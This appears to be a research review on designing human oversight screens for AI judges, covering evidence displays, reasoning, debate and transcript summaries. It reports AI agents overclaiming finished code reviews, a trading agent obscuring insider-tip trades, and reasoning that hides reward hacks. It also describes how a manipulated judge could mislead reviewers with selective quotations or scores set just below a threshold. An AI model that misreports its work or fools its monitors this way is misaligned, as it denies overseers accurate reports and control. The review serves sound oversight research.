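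Whatever the threshold, the screen should show why a passage has no mark. The AI may have found nothing, found something just below the threshold, or been unable to assess the passage, and on most screens these look alike. Distinguishing them takes little space. No experiment here tested whether this would restore the lost sensitivity, but it would at least give the reviewer back information that the threshold had removed. The distinction matters more where someone may be manipulating the AI judge. If the threshold is 10, an attacker who lowers a score to 9 removes the mark, and the reviewer sees the same blank as she would for a score of 0.

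## Showing the AI's reasoning or only its evidence

An AI judge that assesses text can mark a suspicious passage, explain its verdict, and quote the sources it used. The explanation might help a reviewer find the AI's mistake, or it might lead her to accept it. Jain and colleagues tried to separate these effects by varying which parts of one AI judge's output people saw and measuring how often they then rated correctly.

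### Ten versions of one screen

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority rating served as the correct answer.

The AI judge was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers trained on demonstrations written by people. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for each claim, selected quotations from the results, explained whether the quotations supported the claims, and gave its verdict. A sentence counted as inaccurate if any of its claims was inaccurate. The quotations were word for word, so the judge could choose a bad quotation but couldn't invent one.

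To measure the judge's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. The most common rating became the verdict, and the share of runs that gave that rating was the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. This number measures the judge's consistency. It tracked the judge's accuracy fairly well on these sentences, but an input that led the judge to the same wrong rating on every run would get a confidence of 100%.

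The human raters were crowdworkers without special skill in fact-checking. The researchers divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group had no AI help and did its own research online. Eight groups saw different selections from the judge's output:

- search results, meaning the judge's queries and short snippets from the pages it found
- evidence, meaning the quotations it selected, which always appeared together with the search results
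- reasoning, meaning the list of claims with an explanation of each
- the verdict
- the confidence, as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

The tenth group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The judge was right on only 60.5% of them, so a person had a real chance to do better.

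### Quotations helped, and full explanations misled

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper doesn't state the 45% in its text, but that figure follows from the other two in the row and the judge's 60.5% accuracy. The paper also gives two values for the unaided average, 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% three times in the appendix. Only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts.

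Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it led to over-reliance in the strict sense, because raters did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

The same figures give catch rates and false overturn rates if any rating that differs from the AI's counts as an overturn. Unaided raters caught 61.5% of wrong verdicts and overturned 28.7% of correct ones, a difference of 33 percentage points. With evidence the difference was 43 points, so those raters were better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters agree with the AI more often, but the difference was about 31 points, so they were no better than unaided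 raters at knowing when to agree.

The groups that saw other combinations show that the effect doesn't depend only on how much detail is on the screen. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, although raters spent longest on that screen. A verdict shown alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, but a verdict shown with its confidence did (p = 0.042). Given the regression results, I would not rely on that last contrast.

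Among the displays whose effects were not statistically significant, the largest estimated loss was almost as large as the loss from showing a verdict with its confidence. Either loss would lower accuracy from 61.5% to roughly 53%. A bare verdict may therefore mislead people too, by an amount that groups of 72 are too small to detect.

The confidence display failed in much the same way as the confidence scores in the pathology experiment. The screen described 65% confidence as "low", so all 280 of these sentences had low confidence readings, yet raters still followed wrong verdicts. The raters had also passed a quiz about the task, and the screen warned them in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

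A team that tested these displays on a different set of cases could easily pick the wrong one. Compared with evidence alone, the fuller display raises accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when the AI is wrong. If those differences held everywhere, the fuller display would give higher average accuracy whenever the AI erred in fewer than about 26% of cases. This AI judge erred in 12.3% of the full set, so a test on the full set might favour the fuller display, even though people catch the fewest errors with it.

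### Routing, and what practice did to the benefit

On the full set, the AI judge was right 87.7% of the time. Unaided people were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote among several raters. But people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low, so routing those sentences to people could be more accurate than relying on either alone.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
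|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 87.7% |
| AI judge, with unaided people on the 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI judge, with evidence-assisted people on those 280 | 91.3% |

Both increases were statistically significant. By these figures, about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences it decided alone, so even perfect ratings on the other 280 would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain from routing would probably be somewhat smaller on a new set.

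The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% is harder to credit to the evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the experiment, while the evidence-assisted ratings came from a later round open to all previous participants, and some of those raters had already practised.

In a further round, practice raised unaided raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above that of the evidence-assisted group in the earlier round. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. With routing and majority votes, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence-assisted raters.

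The fullest display, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). When the display omitted the confidence, the drop was not statistically significant.

Professional reviewers do the same task every day, so this last round probably resembles their situation better than the first. For them, the case for leaving out the AI's conclusions is stronger than the case for adding its quotations. However, some raters in the unaided group may have used the evidence display in an earlier round, learned from it how to search, and kept that skill once the display was gone.

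### Explanations against retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar pattern with a different AI system and different material. In the experiment, 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims each, which other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some crowdworkers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation based on those paragraphs, or both.

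| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people did about equally well on average with the passages (73%) and the explanation (74%), and the explanation took less time, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5. But people shown the explanation caught only 35% of the AI's errors, and a manager who saw just the averages would choose it anyway.

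People shown both the explanations and the passages still did worse when the explanation was wrong than people shown only the passages (43% against 54%), even though they took 2.7 minutes per claim and so evidently read the passages. With 16 people per group and about four wrong explanations each, that gap is imprecise. But it is in the same direction as the larger fall that Jain and colleagues found when they added reasoning and a verdict to evidence.

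People who saw only the explanation and still rejected a wrong one had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. The model was GPT-3.5. A more capable one would contradict itself less often, and someone who wanted to mislead the reader would remove the contradictions.

The two experiments also differ in what "unaided" means. Si and colleagues' claim-only group had to guess or rely on what they knew, while the unaided DeepMind raters could search the web. The DeepMind comparison is therefore a harder test for any display and more relevant to reviewers who have other ways to check.

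### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. This could explain these results without assuming that people are simply too trusting. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so if checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

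They tested this with mazes in which people had to find the one real exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. This benefit disappeared when the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, because following the words through the maze took a lot of effort. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this display accepted a wrong answer.

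Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation. A path through a maze is unusual because anyone who follows it to the exit without meeting a wall knows that the answer is right.

A quotation saves the reviewer from searching for the relevant passage and gives her something to compare with the AI's claim. A paragraph of the AI's reasoning saves her much less work, because she would still have to read the quotations to know whether the reasoning was sound. It also offers her a conclusion she can adopt without reading them.

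One of the DeepMind results is hard to explain on this account. If people over-rely on the AI because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them for accuracy should help. It did in the maze experiments, where people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

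The difference may arise because looking harder at a maze will reveal the wall, while reading a fluent but mistaken argument more carefully may only make it more convincing. Every AI display in the DeepMind experiment increased the time people spent on each sentence, which also suggests that they weren't just clicking through.

Designers therefore need explanations that are easy to check and that look different when the verdict is wrong, as the path through the wall did. If a program can detect that difference, as it could in the maze, the pipeline should reject the verdict automatically and save the reviewer's time for errors that a program can't find.

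### Genuine quotations, chosen to mislead

None of these experiments used a manipulated AI judge. The maze explanations always exposed the error, whereas a manipulator would try to hide it. The DeepMind judge's mistakes were not deliberate, and its quotations may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they sorted cases by whether the final verdict was right, without assessing the evidence separately.

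Misleading evidence may therefore have done harm even though evidence did no harm on average when the AI was wrong. Suppose half of the wrong verdicts came with sound quotations, which raised accuracy to 75%, and half came with misleading ones, which lowered it to 53%. The average would be 64%, as in the experiment. If a manipulator made sure all the quotations were misleading, accuracy would fall to 53%, below the 61.5% people achieved unaided.

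It is easy to mislead someone with genuine quotations. A sample display in the DeepMind paper concerns vitamin C in strawberries. One quoted source gives 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams of fresh fruit, another gives 58.8, and a third gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 milligrams. The AI uses the 58.8 figure in its reasoning and concludes that strawberries are a good source. Quoting only the 5 milligram figure for the fruit would suggest that 100 grams supplies an eighth of a day's needs. Both numbers come word for word from real sources, so a program that checks quotations would pass either selection.

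The screen warned raters that the quoted text was guaranteed to come from the webpage but could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Such a guarantee could even make badly chosen quotations more persuasive. Many participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues said the quotes from the passages had made ChatGPT's explanations convincing, including when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

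Selecting quotations also made the evidence display useful. Raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations got no measurable benefit. A designer who removes the selection to avoid the risk therefore loses the benefit too, at least for unpractised reviewers.

The DeepMind raters had some protection because they could search the web. A reviewer of an AI agent's private log often has no independent source, so if the AI judge leaves out the damaging line, she may never learn that it exists. Linking each quotation to its place in the original would let her read the lines around it. A second AI system, given the case but not the verdict, could also choose quotations, and a large difference between the two selections would be a reason to look further. This check would help only if the manipulation had not swayed both systems, and these experiments did not test it.

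### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Displayed reasoning also may not describe how the AI reached its verdict. This can happen without any deception, as it did in the DeepMind display. The verdict came from a majority vote over about 33 runs, but raters saw the reasoning from only one. Among the runs that agreed with the majority, the researchers chose the one scored highest by a second model trained on human preferences between outputs. Raters therefore read the most appealing argument available for the verdict, which may partly explain why the wrong arguments were so persuasive.

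Many current AI systems also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, but warns that it doesn't always reflect the model's actual reasoning. A reviewer might see a chain of thought from the AI judge, or from the system under evaluation when she reads its transcript.

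Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that get a high score but defeat the purpose of the task) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

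Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate as those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

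In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in such talk. However, the evidence comes from only one small run and a comparison. No human reviewers were involved, so the figures measure how much was left out of the reasoning, not how many people were misled.

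The same pressure could arise unintentionally in a review pipeline. If developers train an AI judge on whether reviewers approve of its explanations, it may learn to leave out doubtful steps, much as an assistant can learn to hide error messages from its raters. Keeping reviewers' ratings of the explanations out of the judge's training would remove that incentive, but developers would lose a convenient way to make explanations clearer.

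A model may also be able to shape its reasoning on purpose. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist. A team can't assume that a judge's reasoning is candid just because earlier tests found no sign of concealment.

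An admission in the reasoning is still worth showing to a reviewer. If an agent writes that it will edit the test so that its code passes, she knows where to look in the log. If the reasoning contains no admission, she learns much less from it and needs to compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

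## Showing critiques, alternatives and opposing arguments

In the experiments on explanations, the AI judge argued for its own verdict. Researchers in scalable oversight have also designed screens that give the reviewer critiques, alternatives or opposing arguments to weigh against a verdict. The table applies five of these designs to the case of the assistant that wrongly told a user it could not determine the cost of a second floor.

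| Design | What the reviewer would see | Why it should expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The answer, with an AI-written objection that one passage gives a price range | Checking an alleged fault takes less work than searching for one |
| Candidate answers | "No error" and "contradicts its source", each with a short rationale | A wrong verdict appears next to a rival |
| Subtasks | Smaller questions, such as whether any passage mentions a price, some with the AI's answers filled in | Small questions are easier to check, and she can concentrate on those the AI is unsure of |
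| Consultancy | One AI system arguing that the answer is sound and replying to her questions | Her questions may bring out contradictions |
| Debate | Two AI systems, one defending the answer and the other quoting the price range | Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes |

Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate. They usually assign the AI system a side, so that it argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. But a deployed model picks its own side, a setup researchers call open consultancy. Someone who always agrees with an assigned consultant is right half the time, while someone who always agrees with an open one is right as often as the model is. Debate can therefore beat assigned consultancy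 and still be no better than an ordinary review screen.

### Critiques

*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) described an early critique model, CriticGPT. According to Shi and colleagues, individual people did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than the model alone. That overall result doesn't show how people did when the critic was wrong.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) offers some evidence of how critiques affect their readers. It reports on a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference that supplied AI-written reviews of submitted papers. Respondents valued the AI reviews for flagging technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. These responses are opinions rather than measurements of how many errors were caught. Believing a misreading can lead a reviewer to overturn a correct verdict,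 and reading many trivial objections can lead them to skip a serious one.

A critique can also anchor everyone who reads it. In a very small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an anchoring effect, but if the effect is real, showing several reviewers the same critique produces little more than one opinion. The AI system also found no faults in its own critique, although it flagged several in the human critiques.

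### Three candidates, or a set of subtasks

Shi and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on candidate answers and subtasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, participants judged whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other items tested factual knowledge, reasoning and judgments of bias. For each item, three people answered unaided, three saw candidate answers and three saw subtasks. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer in each group as that group's answer.

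For the candidate display, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three possible answers with a short rationale for each. The answers appeared in random order with the model's confidence hidden, so that people would not simply choose the one with the highest confidence. For the subtask display, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident of. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. The model then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

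| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 83.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89.1% | 64.5% |

The left-hand column shows the catch rate, and the middle column follows from other figures in the paper. Both displays reduced the number of catches people made by about two-fifths, but overall accuracy changed by at most two points.

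With candidate answers, people did worse than unaided people would have done by copying the model's answer on some items at random. If the unaided groups had used Sonnet's answer on a random 31% of items, they would have been right on 83.6% of the items that Sonnet got right, the same as the assisted groups. But they would have caught 25% of its errors, while the assisted groups caught 20.6%. By the same calculation, people did slightly better with subtasks than they would have by copying, catching 21.8% of errors instead of 18%.

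The correct answer was often on the screen, but seeing it evidently didn't help people. Two of the datasets had only two possible answers. When Sonnet's favourite in these datasets was wrong and the other candidate was right, people who chose a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% when judging which of two replies a user preferred. These were hard items anyway, since unaided groups were right on only about 28% and 36% of the items Sonnet got wrong in the same datasets.

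One item suggests why. An AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted directly on them. The official label was "not deceptive", because the report disclosed the tips, and all three unaided people agreed. Sonnet's rationale for "deceptive" was that the report "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", while its rationale for "not deceptive" mentioned only "partial disclosure". All three people who read these rationales chose "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided group had been in "not deceptive". The screen did not show which answer Sonnet preferred, but people may have inferred it from the wording.

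Subtasks often left people little to do. In the largest dataset, on cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. A subtask could also contain the verdict. For one pair of chatbot replies, the pre-filled questions included "Which option is better overall?", answered with 100% confidence.

Splitting a question can also create errors that the model did not make. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year had a stated relation to those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the screen showed only its sub-questions. Each of the three participants built on a different pre-filled fact, and each named a different wrong director.

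### How much of the loss the displays caused

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Each method also used a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether candidates or subtasks are the better design.

Their catch rates refer to errors in the model's standalone answer, which sometimes differed from the advice on the screen. On two datasets, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these, a set of factual search questions. But this mismatch can't explain the whole decline. Even if people with candidate answers had caught none of Sonnet's errors in those two datasets, the overall catch rate would have fallen by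 about 12 points, and it fell by 16.

In the experiment, the software that read people's answers on the cultural dataset initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from the subtask screen, which constrained what people could type. That difference produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. A team testing two screens should compare how many answers it discards from each before it compares accuracy.

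An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers was less discouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showed people two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

| | Unaided | Two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
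| Right when the AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The improvement on the other questions could be chance (p = 0.213), and people still adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of those cases. They tended to anchor on the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Most of the gain also disappeared under a majority vote of three people, where accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

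Even so, the catch rate did not fall here, whereas it did in the larger experiment. The choice of questions may explain the difference. When a model is unsure, its second candidate is more likely to be right, and unaided people caught so few errors on these questions that the catch rate had little room to fall. Candidate lists may therefore suit cases where the AI judge is visibly uncertain. But a manipulated judge may be confidently wrong, and Shi and colleagues saw the catch rate fall in cases like that.

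In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, none of the final answers reached with subtasks were correct on the 17 questions about deception. GPT-5-mini had divided the conversations by topic, producing subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues made the model explain how each subtask helped answer the overall question. On logs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents attempt sabotage alongside an ordinary task, individuals with subtasks were then right 68.6% of the time, compared with 56.0% unaided. Gemini alone was right 71.7% of the time, so people may simply have moved towards its answers.

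People's unaided judgment is worth protecting from this influence. Unaided people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A second AI system is more likely than a person to share the first one's mistakes.

### Arguments for both answers

The trading example suggests giving each answer an argument written to support it, rather than having one model comment on both. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI system was usually but not always correct. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question a chatbot freely before deciding, and half first read AI-written arguments for both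 answers.

The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The AI alone scored 75%. But people who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. A designer would want this pattern, but the result on wrong answers comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

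People caught 72 of the AI's 192 wrong answers across both groups. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot simply argued for the correct answer during the conversation, contradicting the answer it had given before the experiment. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a competently deceptive model, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

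Their second experiment gave people better conditions for checking. 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was correct 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, which was in effect a set of subtasks without answers.

The list of suggested questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten people who did the same research without any AI help also scored 73%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

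The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong, even among people who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's argument. A wrong answer may rest on five true statements and one false one, so someone who checks three of the true ones can end up more convinced. A prompt on the reviewer's screen to find and check the statement the verdict depends on could reduce this risk, though neither experiment tested this.

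### Debate with human judges

Debate also lets each side reply to the other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains the hope that an exchange between AI systems will expose logical inconsistencies that a weaker evaluator would struggle to find. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who originally proposed debate in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early results depended on what the debaters knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues review the field and report that short debates failed to improve accuracy in a 2022 reading comprehension experiment. Debate beat consultancy in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with both human and AI judges in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more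 truthful answers* (2024), and found that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues report that in the consultancy trials by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

That contrast is the best argument for showing two sides. A persuasive system is dangerous alone, but an equally persuasive opponent can use the same skill to argue against it. But much of the benefit may have come from the text being hidden from the judge, since debaters could show her evidence that she could not otherwise see. A reviewer with three short passages to read has less to gain from this than one with a 400-line transcript.

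*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with assigned consultancy for factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o advisers who cited sources (two in debate, one in consultancy), and then judged the claim again. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

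The average for consultancy conceals large movements in both directions, which their counts make it possible to reconstruct.

| | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the truth (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for a falsehood (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

People followed the consultant about equally often whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and they didn't get better at knowing when to follow it. Of those who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue against it, only 49.3% kept it. These people had already committed to an answer before hearing a single articulate advocate, and a reviewer who has not yet formed an opinion is unlikely to resist better.

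The more recent experiment by Carro and colleagues covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant.

The two groups started at different accuracies, which weakens this comparison. Because there were only two possible answers, a display that confused people into guessing would have raised the debate group from 41% to 50% and left the consultancy group about where it was. The final accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. The COVID experiment is stronger evidence here, because its two groups started within two points of each other and well above chance.

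Carro and colleagues also combined the separate judgments of several people after a debate. Majority vote gave an accuracy of 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. In another condition, people discussed the question in groups after reading the debate, and the discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A pipeline with several reviewers per case would do better to collect separate votes than to rely on group discussion.

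### When two sides are worth showing

These experiments give good evidence against showing reviewers a single advocate, but weaker evidence that debate improves on the usual review screen. Both recent debate experiments used consultants that argued for a falsehood about half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw opposing outputs were not significantly more accurate overall than unaided raters.

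Showing reviewers both sides also means giving them an argument for the wrong answer in every case, including the many that the AI judge got right. Suppose the judge is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers decide each one from a debate with the 70.1% accuracy of the COVID experiment. They would catch 35 of the 50 errors but wrongly overturn about 284 correct verdicts. Professional reviewers would presumably do better, but the risk of overturning correct verdicts is a reason to reserve debates for cases that another signal has marked as doubtful, or for decisions where a missed error would do serious harm.

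The dishonest debaters in these experiments may also have been unusually poor liars. Developers train models such as Claude to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to an assigned line of argument because the two sides might otherwise have drifted into agreement. A system trying to get a wrong verdict accepted would not need that instruction. If debate helped partly because the dishonest side lied badly, it will help less against a system that is trying to deceive reviewers.

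Some evidence from AI judges suggests that falsehood can have the advantage. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model true or false background beliefs and let them discuss debates in panels of three. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed: they gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. These figures come from AI judges persuading one another, so they don't show that human reviewers would favour a dishonest debater, but they do make it risky to assume that the truth is easier to defend.

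Debate also requires the two sides to genuinely oppose each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists this assumption as a limitation. In a review pipeline, both debaters may be copies of one model reading the same material. Text planted in that material to influence the model can reach both copies, and the reviewer will then see a mild disagreement that leaves out the real problem. Using a different model for each side would make this kind of manipulation harder, but neither of the recent experiments with human judges tried it.

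An honest debater also needs evidence it can show the reviewer. In the second-floor case, it can quote the price range, and the reviewer can confirm the quotation in seconds. If the pipeline gives both debaters a summary that omits the range, one will say that the passages contain no price, and the other will have no evidence to contradict it.

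## Showing summaries of long records

A pipeline can show reviewers three short passages about house prices in full, but it usually has to summarise an AI agent's transcript. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests it ran in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises. The tests produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

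*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) follows one attempt by an agent to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens (fragments of words), 89% of them in work that the main agent delegated to helper agents. A person would need about 650 hours to read it once, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

When a record is long, reviewers get a summary, a list of steps or the agent's final report. What that version leaves out depends partly on who or what wrote it.

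| Author of the summary | What it typically produces | What it can leave out or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent under evaluation | A final report, or notes to itself | Work it skipped, and anything that counts against it |
| A separate model | A narrative, a label for each step, flagged passages | Events it overlooks or misreads, including ones the agent has explained away |
| A fixed program | Counts, timelines, test results | Whatever nobody recorded or told it to count |

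Many screens mix the three. For example, if a separate model summarises the agent's final report, the reviewer sees the agent's claims reworded and may mistake them for independent findings.

### The agent's own account

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how closely an agent's final report matches what it did. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough to fit in the model's working memory. A fixed program then searched the tool results, which record what the agent's commands returned, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared there.

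By this lenient measure, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate model compared each final report with the program's list of files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and recorded which ones the agents reported.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
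| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The last two rows, the misleading reports, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. A reviewer who hadn't read the report would put the chance that the agent had opened every file at 32%. Reading a report that mentions no gaps would raise that chance to 37% at most, since 622 such reports came from incomplete runs and no more than 366 from complete ones. Such a report is therefore very weak evidence of a thorough review.

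Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that work remained. If those readers had seen the program's list, they would also have known where to look. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tool results had included every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

More capable models were no more likely to disclose that their reviews were incomplete. Requiring agents to use helpers led to more complete reviews, but when agents still left files unread, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model.

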